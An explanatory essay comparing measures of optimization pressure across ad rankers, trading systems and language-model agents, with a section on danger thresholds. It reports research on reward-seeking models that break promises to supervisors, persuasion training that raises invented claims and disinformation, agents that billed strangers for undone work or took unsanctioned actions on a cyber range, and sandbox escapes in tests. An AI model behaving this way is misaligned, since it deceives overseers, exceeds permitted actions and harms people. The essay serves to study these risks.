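Yang Yue and colleagues argued for roughly that conclusion in 2025. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models solved more when both had many attempts at each problem.

For example, suppose a base model solves each problem in a set 1% of the time. Training raises the rate to 90% on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the other half. On a single attempt, average success rises from 1% to 45%. With 500 attempts at each problem, the base model solves 99% of the set and the trained model only 50%.

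Other researchers replied in the same year. A team at Nvidia trained a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some tasks the base model never solved in any number of attempts they tried. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected to the counting method, because a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation that helps explain why training tends to concentrate probability on approaches the model already favors. In each update, the expected change in an attempt's probability is proportional to its current probability. With equal reinforcement, an approach the model uses 10% of the time therefore gains 100,000 times as much probability as one it uses once in a million attempts. If developers draw 1,000 attempts per update, the rare approach will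 turn up only about once in 1,000 updates. But the equation also includes the influence of other attempts, so a rare approach can grow because it shares steps with a common one. Long training on varied tasks gives this more chances to happen, which fits the result from Nvidia.

Part of the disagreement is over what to call a new ability. Wahi notes that a language model normally gives some positive probability to every string of limited length, so strictly speaking training never adds a behaviour that was impossible before. It changes how many attempts the behaviour takes. If an attempt costs $100, an ability that works once in a million tries costs $100 million per success, and many real tasks don't allow a second attempt. For anyone worried about what an agent might do, a rise in the success rate from one in a million to one half matters whether or not we call the ability new.

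### Twelve runs out of twelve

A cyber test by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, shows that spending and effect can be only loosely related. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for three OpenAI models on a cyber range, a simulated company network that an agent tries to break into without human help. This range, Zero Energy, had no deliberately planted way in, unlike the institute's earlier ones. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports the costs and times.

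| Model | Completed runs solved | Median cost of a solve | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No solves | No solves |

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching it. A setup error gave the agents more access to internal systems than the institute intended, so they started much like an attacker who already has a foothold, though without login credentials. However, they had no internet access. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the agents had less to navigate but fewer ways in.

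If we measured pressure by the cost of each run, GPT-6 Astra would have applied about two and a half times as much as its successor to get the same result. Including training costs might change that order, since a better-trained model has done more of its searching in advance. We also can't tell from prices what Sol lacked. The institute thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so we know only that it failed within a particular budget.

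The result doesn't translate into a definite number of bits either. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%. If Sol failed all 12 of its own attempts, its true rate could be as high as 22%. Moving from 22% to 78% takes only about 1 bit. If Sol's true rate were one in a billion, the figure would be at least 23 bits, even with Astra at 78%. Distinguishing between these cases would require far more runs of the weaker model, which nobody has much reason to pay for.

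Small differences on short tasks may explain part of the gap. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on short network-attack challenges, compared with 94% for Sol. On finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the figures were 100% and 85%. If an attack required 50 steps in a row and an agent had a 94% chance of completing each one, it would succeed 4.5% of the time. At 85% per step, it would succeed about once in 3,400 attempts. This calculation exaggerates the effect because real agents can retry failed steps, but a modest advantage on each step can still become decisive over a long task.

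Irregular also measured how well the models avoided detection, and the two scored 52% and 51%. Zero Energy hardly tested this skill because it had no human defenders. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but the institute also called its network hardened, so Irregular and the institute may use the word differently.

Using more tokens at run time helps at least some models. On an earlier range, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview were still completing more steps after 100 million tokens, according to the institute's results as relayed by the blog monkfrom.earth. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed far fewer steps at the same token counts. At 0.01 nats per token, a 100-million-token run would be a million nats from its base policy, regardless of how many steps it completed.

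### Learning what the grader wants

A cyber range has a clear goal, but in much of an agent's training the goal is a high score from a grader, which is a proxy for what the developer wants. Alex Meinke, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, distinguishes two problems, either of which can occur without the other (*Alex Meinke's Shortform*, 2026). In reward hacking, a model gets a high score through actions its designers didn't intend. In reward-seeking, it works out what would score highly and acts on that. A model might be reward-seeking without reward hacking if it refrains from tampering with a coding test only because it expects a grader to catch any cheating. It then behaves as intended, but has no such reason to do so when there is no grader.

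KL divergence can fail to distinguish a reward-seeking model from a well-intentioned one. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, the two models can give identical answers, which makes the divergence between them zero on those tasks. They differ only where what the grader rewards conflicts with what the developer wants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such conflicts artificially. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy further on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task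 that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

A copy of an early version broke the promise 40% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing and 24% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 percentage points. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points. Both sets of documents made the early version break the promise less often than before, perhaps because so much text about honesty had an effect of its own, so the gap is more informative than either rate.

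The team found the same trend in harmless choices. They invented coding-style preferences, such as using double quotation marks, and tested them on 14 coding evaluations. Later versions more closely followed the preferences attributed to the grader, while preferences that involved no grader had a roughly constant effect. So a change in punctuation, which looked like noise in the 1,000-nat estimate, can show whose preferences an agent is trying to satisfy.

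*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This was a single project by a course participant on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result. But it suggests that the amount or kind of training matters, and counting episodes wouldn't show which of the two it is.

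Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for describing the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Variety in the training tasks could be one such pressure. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make models rely more on tracking the grader's preferences, because that strategy scores well in many environments. Suppose a developer spreads 100,000 episodes evenly over 100 environments. A trick that works in only one environment is reinforced in 1,000 episodes. A habit of working out what the grader checks can be reinforced in all 100,000, if what the model learns in one environment carries over to the rest. If all the episodes came from one environment, the trick and the habit would have equal opportunities for reinforcement. Two training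 runs with the same compute can therefore favour quite different behaviour.

### More tools, fewer checks

Graders also have more to check when agents have more tools. Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that evaluation can't keep up. In their model, each tool adds at least one aspect of quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If a tenth of all pairs interact, there are at least 14.5 aspects on average with 10 tools and at least 595 with 100. A developer who runs one check per tool covers at most 69% of the aspects with 10 tools and 17% with 100. Coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

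The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every aspect needs its own check. One test of whether a finished program works can cover many interactions between tools. The coverage figure also gives a misplaced comma the same weight as a deleted database, so low coverage needn't mean great harm. Still, a developer could easily write rules for each tool and miss a problem that arises when an agent combines them.

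Something similar seems to have contributed to a real incident. OpenAI describes another AI Security Institute test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions listed which networks it could attack and several systems that were off limits. The institute had also given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, but had not explicitly told them what they could use it for. While looking for a way into the simulated network, Sol took two unsanctioned actions. The institute said the missing instruction may have contributed. Sol is the same model that failed every attempt at Zero Energy, where it had no internet access.

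## Placing the three systems side by side

This comparison uses three illustrative systems in place of real ones: a ranker that fills a slot from ten million ads, a trader who is right on 51% of even bets, and an agent that succeeds at a 20-step task half the time and writes 100,000 tokens per attempt. The table gives their scores on the four measures, with the baseline in brackets. Compute needs no baseline, so its column lists what the count leaves out instead.

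| System | Bits of selection | KL divergence | Best-of-n equivalent | Search compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad ranker, per slot | 23.3 by predicted score (random eligible ad) | None: zero or infinite for deterministic rankers (last year's ranker) | 150 by true value (random eligible ad); 1.03 by conversions (last year's ranker) | None: Meta gives a response time but no count of operations |
| Trading system, per bet | 0.0003, from the total over a million bets (coin toss) | None: firms don't publish order probabilities (previous version) | 1.03 by correct calls (coin toss) | At most 30,000 processor cycles for a fast order, leaving out research |
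| Language-model agent, per task | 20 for a success (base model) | At least 9 bits by result, 1,443 by token (base model) | 727,000 by success rate (base model) | 2 × 10¹⁶ operations at 100 billion parameters, leaving out training |

The figure of 1.03 appears twice because someone tossing a coin would need 1.03 tries per bet to match the trader, and last year's ranker would need 1.03 tries per slot to match the new one. Yet if we record only success or failure, the trader's KL divergence from its baseline is 44 times the ranker's. Raising a probability from 50% to 51% takes the same number of extra tries as raising one from 1% to 1.03%, but it changes the distribution much more. Two systems can therefore score the same on one measure and very differently on another, even when both measures use the same data.

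### A different winner for each accounting

Ad rankers have by far the largest total if we add up the bits over a day. Ten billion ad slots at 23.3 bits each come to 233 billion bits. Ten billion is a cautious assumption for Meta, which estimated that users saw 15 billion high-risk scam ads a day. A million agent tasks at 1,443 bits each come to 1.4 billion bits, and the trader's million bets come to about 290 bits.

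The ranker looks weak when measured by improvement over the previous version. It gains 0.04 bits per slot, while the agent, whose predecessor is the base model, gains at least 9 bits per task. The agent is also far ahead of the other systems by KL divergence over a whole task, at 1,443 bits, but this lead depends on the choice to count a task as one decision. If each token counts as a decision, the agent's figure falls to 0.014 bits per decision, and the ranker leads again.

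The trader comes last in bits per decision, but its gains compound, while an ad ranker that chooses well doesn't get a bigger slot to fill next. By Kelly's formula, a trader that wins 51% of its even-money bets doubles its money about every 3,500 bets. It can then make bets twice as large, as long as the market absorbs them.

### Why small choices don't add up to a large one

Choosing ads for eleven slots, each from a list of ten million, amounts to about 256 bits, the length of a common type of encryption key. Filling the slots takes at most 110 million comparisons, because the ranker can search each list separately. Guessing the key takes around $10^{77}$ attempts, because nothing reveals when a guess is partly right. In general, $k$ separate choices from lists of $N$ options take $kN$ evaluations, while one blind choice with the same number of bits takes $N^k$. Adding the bits is correct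 in both cases, but the total doesn't show whether they came from many easy searches or one impossible search.

The slots also have separate outcomes, so a bad ad for one person doesn't make the ranker's choices for everyone else less valuable. But one uncorrected mistake in the agent's 20 steps can make the other 19 worthless.

We could instead score the ranker on a single outcome, such as the day's total conversions. Suppose the old ranker converts 1% of ten billion slots and the new one converts 1.03%. If the slots are independent, the chance of the old ranker reaching the new total by luck is about one in $2^{65{,}000}$, so the new ranker scores 65,000 bits for a 3% increase in conversions. With enough slots, even a tiny increase is almost impossible to get by luck, so the score mostly reflects the number of slots.

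The reverse can also happen. Suppose a platform used ten million slots to raise a candidate's chance of winning an election from one in eight to certainty. The ranker would score 233 million bits if measured slot by slot but only 3 bits if measured by who won, even though the election result is much more consequential.

### Language models that write ads

A fairer test would keep the task fixed and change the kind of system. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. Its language model, AdLlama, rewrites an advertiser's text, and the advertiser decides which versions to run. The Meta team started from a model trained to imitate curated ads, then used reinforcement learning to raise its score from a reward model. The reward model had learned from about 7 million pairs of past ads that differed only in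 their text. In each pair, the ad with the higher click-through rate counted as better.

For ten weeks in early 2024, the team randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model. Click-through was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%. Given the standard error, the true gain could be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. At 6.7%, AdLlama is equivalent to best-of-1.07, or 0.1 bits. Meta's new ranking model, which raised click-through by 5%, scored 0.07 bits. The two scores are reasonably comparable because both are based on clicks per ad shown and use an earlier version as the baseline.

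Some of the 6.7% gain may come from Meta's ad ranker rather than from the language model. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which gave the ranker more to choose from, and it favours the versions that perform best.

The proxy was also poor. On new pairs, the reward model picked the ad with more clicks only about 57% of the time. If scores and click-through rates both follow bell curves, this implies a correlation of about 0.22. Best-of-64 with such a proxy would improve the true click-through rate by less than choosing the better of two ads with perfect knowledge. (Noise in the recorded rates probably makes the reward model look somewhat worse than it is.)

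Jiang and colleagues saw overoptimization during training. The reward model's score kept rising, but the ads eventually became repetitive or irrelevant. The team chose an earlier version of the ad-generating model, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human ratings. They note that clicks are a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to train on easily.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked directly for harm. They trained two open 8-billion-parameter models to sell products, win votes for political candidates and get engagement on social media. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, 20 simulated readers voted, and training reinforced the winner. This is best-of-2 selection, and a model that imitated it perfectly would beat the untrained model two-thirds of the time if the readers ranked messages consistently.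 The trained models won between 50% and 59% of their contests.

Similar gains came with very different changes in harm. One model won 56.3% of its sales contests after training, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.41%. The other won 57.5% of its social media contests, and the share of its posts containing disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%. With the same training method on the social media task, the first model won 52.4%, and the share of its posts containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

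The headline numbers for sales and elections need care because the paper's abstract pairs a gain from one training run with an increase in harm from another. The harm also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated readers by traits such as age and income instead of by biography, the models still gained votes and sales. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, but election disinformation didn't change on average. The sales result carried over to people, who preferred the trained model's text in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

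Stronger training can shift beliefs much more. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train small language models as prosecutors in historical criminal trials, with another language model as the juror. The juror began with a 10% belief in conviction. A 4-billion-parameter prosecutor raised this to an average of 59% before training and 96% after 100 training steps. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Logical arguments also went with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from lies. Wei and colleagues got the best results by combining guidance, honest examples and a penalty for misaligned strategies.

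### Language models that trade

In trading, by contrast, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) found that none of its 91 backtests showed a significant return beyond what exposure to the market and to common investment styles would explain. In the median run, those exposures accounted for 78% of the return. The backtests covered six models in three periods of the US stock market: a rally, a slow fall, and a crash with its rebound. The agents chose among 56 large companies once a week, using prices and news.

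Wang also replaced each choice with a random stock from the same sector on the same day. A run's average decision ranked at the 54th percentile of these alternatives, where no skill gives 50. This is equivalent to keeping the best of 1.17 random runs, and Wang found no evidence that it was better than chance. The models that El and Zou trained with readers' comments won an average of 54% of their election contests against their untrained versions, which also gives 1.17. A persuasive campaign writer and a stock picker with no detectable skill therefore get the same score.

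Backtests can mislead. A simple rule for trading on company news earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date. The same rule lost 0.067% per trade when Wang used the actual publication times, because many headlines had come out after the market closed.

Live markets avoid that problem, and there the models have often lost money. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to bet on future events. They lost between 16% and 31% in 57 days on Kalshi, a prediction market, and an average of 1.1% over a shorter period on Polymarket, another prediction market. How much research a model did was not correlated with its results. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, ten models traded mainly currencies for six weeks in 2026, and their returns ranged from −15.1% to 9.9%. The model with the largest loss made more than 1,000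 trades, while the most profitable made between 500 and 800.

Some results are better but hard to attribute to the language model. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an account that gained 34.5% in under six months, compared with 14.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. However, the account ran on deterministic fallback rules, and its largest fall from a peak was deeper than the fund's.

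These losses are compatible with good forecasting. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) cites evidence that the best language models match the market's probabilities and still fail to break even. Under Kelly's formula, a forecast identical to the market's odds has zero KL divergence from them, so it earns nothing before fees and loses money after them. The market price is a very strong baseline because it already includes what other traders know.

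The language models did not outperform the fast trading programs, although they used far more compute. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes 1,000 tokens before a trade uses hundreds of millions of times as many operations as one processor core can complete in ten microseconds. Fast trading programs get prices sooner, and their owners designed them to profit from that. Wang's agents had public news and a weekly schedule, and their models were small or mid-sized, so stronger ones might do better. AdLlama learned from millions of past results on its own task, whereas trading results give a model much less to learn from because a small edge is hard to tell from luck.

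Agents with the same goal of making money can also behave very differently when they have more options. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models each got $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. One billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and another sent bulk email to job seekers. None of the seven earned any revenue. Ranked by profit, they would fall below many of the trading agents, even though the trading agents could do nothing worse than place bad orders.

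### Is a common unit still worth having?

Supporters of a common scale can point out that Shannon's bits also began as an abstraction. Order-of-magnitude estimates can be useful even without a perfect definition. For example, the ad ranker's ceiling of 23.3 bits per slot rules out a search through trillions of options.

However, Shannon's unit became universal because he proved bits were interchangeable. A channel that carries 1,000 bits per second can carry speech, text or pictures, as long as the source produces fewer bits than that. Nobody has proved a similar theorem for optimization. A ranker can't use its 23 bits of ad selection to choose a trade. Kelly's result comes closest, because it converts bits into doublings of money, but it applies only to bets. The attempt to derive a better measure from six reasonable requirements produced expected utility, whose scale somebody still has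 to choose.

Comparing the systems by order of magnitude helps only when they differ by more than the accounting methods do. The ranker's score changes almost 600-fold depending on whether it is measured against a random ad or last year's ranker. The agent's KL divergence changes 160-fold depending on whether it is calculated from a count of successes or a count of tokens. Many of the gaps between systems are no larger than these, so an analyst's choice of accounting method can often determine which system scores highest.

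A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised a more basic objection, using the example of two identical agents, one given an easy task and the other an impossible one. If the measure rates them equally, it ignores what they achieved, but if it rates the first one higher, it is measuring the task. The commenter concluded that only agents with the same goal should be compared. Another participant replied that the agent with the easy task probably does have more optimization power, but agreed that comparing across goals can be unfair.

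The same discussion includes a practical answer to the complaint that a baseline exists only in the observer's mind, which is to find the baseline by experiment. To measure a room-tidying robot, an experimenter puts it in a messy room and records the result, then sets up the same room without it. If the room would end up tidy without the robot once in 2,048 times, a tidy room with the robot scores 11 bits. A/B tests work the same way.

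Two systems of the same type can be compared if they are tested under the same conditions. A company can compare this year's ad ranker with last year's by showing both the same ads and splitting users between them at random. Comparing the bits measured in each year doesn't work if the number of ads also changed. The AI Security Institute could compare OpenAI's models because they all attacked the same network, but the comparison can't be exact because the weakest model's success rate is missing.

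Different kinds of systems can be measured on one scale if they are tested under the same conditions. For example, a hedge fund could run its own program on Wang's markets, with the same 56 companies and weekly schedule, and score it against the same random stocks. The result would show which system chose stocks better under those rules. It wouldn't show how well the fund's program would perform at its usual speed and with its usual data, or what the language model could do with a web browser and a bank account.

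## Where a danger threshold could lie

Agreeing on how to count bits would not settle how many bits are dangerous. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, proposed one answer in 2015. Her quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. The base distribution might consist of actions a person could take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them.

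MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it crashes the market. A maximizer would cause a crash if that made the most money. A quantilizer would do so only as often as crash-causing strategies appear among the top-scoring human ones.

### A limit of 20 bits

A quantilizer discards all actions outside the top fraction $q$ and makes each remaining action $1/q$ times as likely as before. If harm can't be negative, expected harm therefore rises by a factor of at most $1/q$, which is 10 for the top 10% of actions and 100 for the top 1%. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep expected harm within this limit.

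Suppose that an action from the base distribution causes a disaster with probability one in a billion, and that we would tolerate one in a thousand. The quantilizer can then multiply the risk by a million, so the limit is

$$\log_2 \frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-9}} \approx 20 \text{ bits}.$$

Best-of-$n$ makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely, so it has the same kind of guarantee, and the limit allows a million candidates.

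The calculation assumes the worst case, in which every disastrous action scores in the top millionth. If disasters were unrelated to the score, selection wouldn't make them any more likely. The risk is therefore tolerable up to twenty bits, but going past that level doesn't necessarily cause a disaster.

Long tasks use up the allowance quickly. An agent that picks from the top half of its options at each of 20 steps uses only one bit per step, but it can make a particular sequence of actions $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as likely. If an agent had to spread the same 20 bits over 100,000 tokens, it could use only 0.0002 bits per token, enough to discard about one part in 7,200 of the base model's probability each time. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to series of decisions and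 gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes a form of independence between costs.

### The same risk for under 0.02 bits

KL divergence gives a very different limit. Suppose a policy raises the probability of the disaster from one in a billion to one in a thousand and otherwise behaves exactly as before. Its KL divergence from the base policy is

$$0.001 \log_2 10^6 + 0.999 \log_2 0.999 \approx 0.0185 \text{ bits}.$$

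The disaster has become a million times as likely, a 20-bit increase, but only one case in a thousand contributes those 20 bits to the average.

A developer who relied on a KL limit alone would have to set it at 0.0185 bits to guarantee a risk of at most one in a thousand. That would rule out even best-of-2, which has a KL divergence of 0.28 bits and can at most double the one-in-a-billion risk. Another policy with the same divergence could cause the disaster 1.3% of the time.

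### When huge errors are not rare enough

A proxy's errors have heavy tails if enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

For example, suppose the base policy scores above $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, for any $x \geq 1$. Its average score is 2, and it scores above a million once in a trillion attempts. A policy that scores above a million once in 100,000 attempts has an average of 22 and a KL divergence from the base policy of only 0.00015 nats. A policy that scores above a billion once in 100 million attempts can also average 22, with a KL divergence about 700 times smaller. If the base policy's scores followed a bell curve instead, a KL divergence of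 0.00015 nats could raise the average by at most 0.017 standard deviations.

If the extra score is all error, the true objective stays where it was. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but it means only that the optimization was worthless. A real catastrophe would also require the high-scoring actions to do harm. The proof shows only that policies can gain score without improving the true objective, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely produce a different kind of policy.

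They proved a reassuring result for errors that have light tails and are independent of the true value. In that case, relaxing the KL penalty raises the true objective without limit, as long as the true objective has no maximum. Light tails aren't enough without independence. Suppose true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except for answers within 1 of the average, where its error has a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the very highest scores then belong to these middling answers, so extreme selection gives an average true value of about 1. (The paper puts the limit at zero, which seems to be a slip.)

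Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. The best text they found had a probability of $e^{-1340}$ under the base model, so using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. Limiting KL divergence is therefore a good defence against an exploit this improbable, but a poor one against a disaster with a probability of one in a billion.

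Trading is an awkward case because financial returns have heavy tails. A developer could cap the reward, but Kwa and colleagues point out that the agent would then have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

### A penalty that notices rare actions

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends the chi-squared divergence instead. It averages the ratio of new to old probabilities, rather than the logarithm of that ratio, and subtracts 1. The policy with a 0.001 chance of disaster scores about 1,000 on this measure, because the disaster's ratio of a million, weighted by 0.001, adds 1,000 to the average.

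For each measure, the table shows the limit that would guarantee that a risk starting at one in a billion stays at or below one in a thousand. It also gives the largest $n$ for which best-of-$n$ sampling would stay within that limit, assuming no ties.

| What the developer limits | Limit | Largest best-of-$n$ allowed |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.0185 bits | 1 (no selection) |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1,000 | About 2,000 |
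| Largest ratio for any action | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The disaster and the tolerated risk are the same in every row. The limits differ because each must account for the worst policy with a given reading, and a KL reading allows much worse policies than a cap on the largest ratio does.

Laidlaw and colleagues also derive a guarantee about the true objective. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. If the average proxy reward rises by $G$ standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least

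$$\frac{1}{r}\left(G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

standard deviations. For best-of-$n$ with bell-curve proxy scores and a correlation of 0.5, this guarantees an improvement for up to five candidates. With a correlation of 0.9, it does so for a little under 60. More candidates might still help, but the formula no longer promises it.

For tasks with many steps, the penalty applies to the situations a policy reaches as well as to its actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than usual at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

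With no penalty, the true reward in this simulation fell from −73,000 to −599,000. With the best KL penalty on actions, it ended at about the starting level, and with the best chi-squared penalty on situations and actions, it rose to −48,000. The two penalties differed little in an experiment with a language model, where each answer counted as one decision. The true reward there was 16.9 with chi-squared and 16.8 with KL, compared with 16.4 for the base policy. The results with penalties are for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer normally can't see the true reward.

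### How much a safe proxy has to contain

Another possible threshold is the amount of information about the true objective that a proxy must carry before a highly capable agent can safely maximize it. Marklund and colleagues ask how much is needed, and define a catastrophe as expected performance below some safety level between two reference levels. The higher level is the best an agent could expect to do if it knew nothing about its environment or what people want. For instance, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would fall over and lie there. The lower level is the performance of a very capable agent that maximizes a goal unrelated to what people want. Such an agent might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

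Call the safety level $V$, and let $b$ be the lower level plus half its standard deviation. Let $a$ be the attainability of the easiest outcome to bring about: the probability, averaged over possible environments, that an agent which knows its environment could produce that exact outcome. To stay at or above the safety level, the proxy must carry at least

$$\frac{1}{a}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{b} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-b}\right]$$

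bits of information about the true objective. The part in brackets grows as good outcomes become rarer. The factor $1/a$ is there because the good outcomes that the designer identifies may turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to supply alternatives.

With an attainability of one in a million, a safety level of 0.5 and a $b$ of 0.01, the brackets come to 2.33 bits and the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. That is not much data. It would fit in 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. A human comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, and Meta trained the reward model for AdLlama on about 7 million pairs of ads. (Reaching the minimum doesn't make a proxy safe, because the theorem says only what a safe one requires.)

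Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive, suggesting that one outcome could take terabytes to specify and that a designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. However, the brackets measure how hard it is to find any safe outcome, not how long it takes to describe a particular one. They would reach a terabyte at a safety level of 0.5 only if $b$ were about $2^{-16\text{ trillion}}$.

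The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. A second version relaxes this by assuming independence only between groups of outcomes, with the same reward for every outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this doesn't necessarily help, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But the formula uses the most attainable group. If "the agent switches itself off and the engineers carry on" counts as one group, an agent could almost always bring it about, and the minimum would fall from 2.3 million bits to about 2.3.

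The agent in the theorem also knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, whereas deployed systems do neither. Developers commonly stop training early and freeze the model's weights, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe. The theorem does not cover a designer who keeps correcting the objective after seeing what the agent does.

Their result on limited pressure, Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. Several policies may look equally good to an agent that knows nothing, even though some of them work better in the environment. If a proxy carries a tiny amount of information about which ones work better, leaning slightly towards the policies it favours raises the average true reward. The proof establishes that a helpful amount of pressure exists but not how large it is, so the paper gives no threshold for any real system.

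### The missing probability of disaster

The 20-bit limit depends on only two numbers, but one of them is the baseline probability of disaster. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses quantilizers, asks how anyone would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable risk, but doesn't supply a figure. The limit is 20 bits if the baseline is one in a billion, 10 bits if it is one in a million, and 30 bits if it is one in a trillion.

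Testing can't feasibly show that a language-model agent's base model almost never causes a disaster. To show with 95% confidence that it does so in fewer than one in a billion tasks, a developer would need to run about 3 billion tasks without a disaster. At $100 each, that would cost $300 billion. The developer can calculate the base model's probability of writing any particular text, but not its total probability of causing a disaster, because nobody can list all the texts that would lead to one.

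An ad platform could show billions of random ads at little expense, but a single ad hardly ever causes a disaster. The harms people worry about, such as swinging an election, come from the combined effect of millions of ads. The baseline for that kind of harm would be an election in which everyone saw random ads, and each election allows only one trial.

For trading, the baseline depends on what other traders are doing. A random order to sell $4.1 billion of futures might cause little disruption on a calm day and a crash on a volatile one. Too few crashes have happened to estimate the probability of one for each kind of day.

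The baseline also changes with the actions available. A language model has no chance of deleting a company's database if it has no access to it. With an administrator's password, the base model has some chance of deleting it by mistake, and any later selection can multiply that chance. A quantilizer never takes an action with a baseline probability of zero, however small $q$ is. A working limit on orders would have prevented most of Knight Capital's loss. Making dangerous actions unavailable can therefore do more for safety than reducing the pressure by several bits.

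A system's good record under low optimization pressure is also weak evidence of how it will behave under high pressure. According to *Embedded Agency*, the four forms of Goodhart's law tend to appear in this order as optimization increases: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. The adversarial form is especially hard to spot early, because an adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over. The order is rough and doesn't provide a scale that works across systems. For example, fraudsters already exploit ad rankers that only choose from a menu.

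### Thresholds based on dangerous abilities

The thresholds AI companies use don't depend on any of these measures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and the Critical level if it could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds either.

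In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced in September that its Astra model was the first to reach this level. In expert-led tests, Astra had escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

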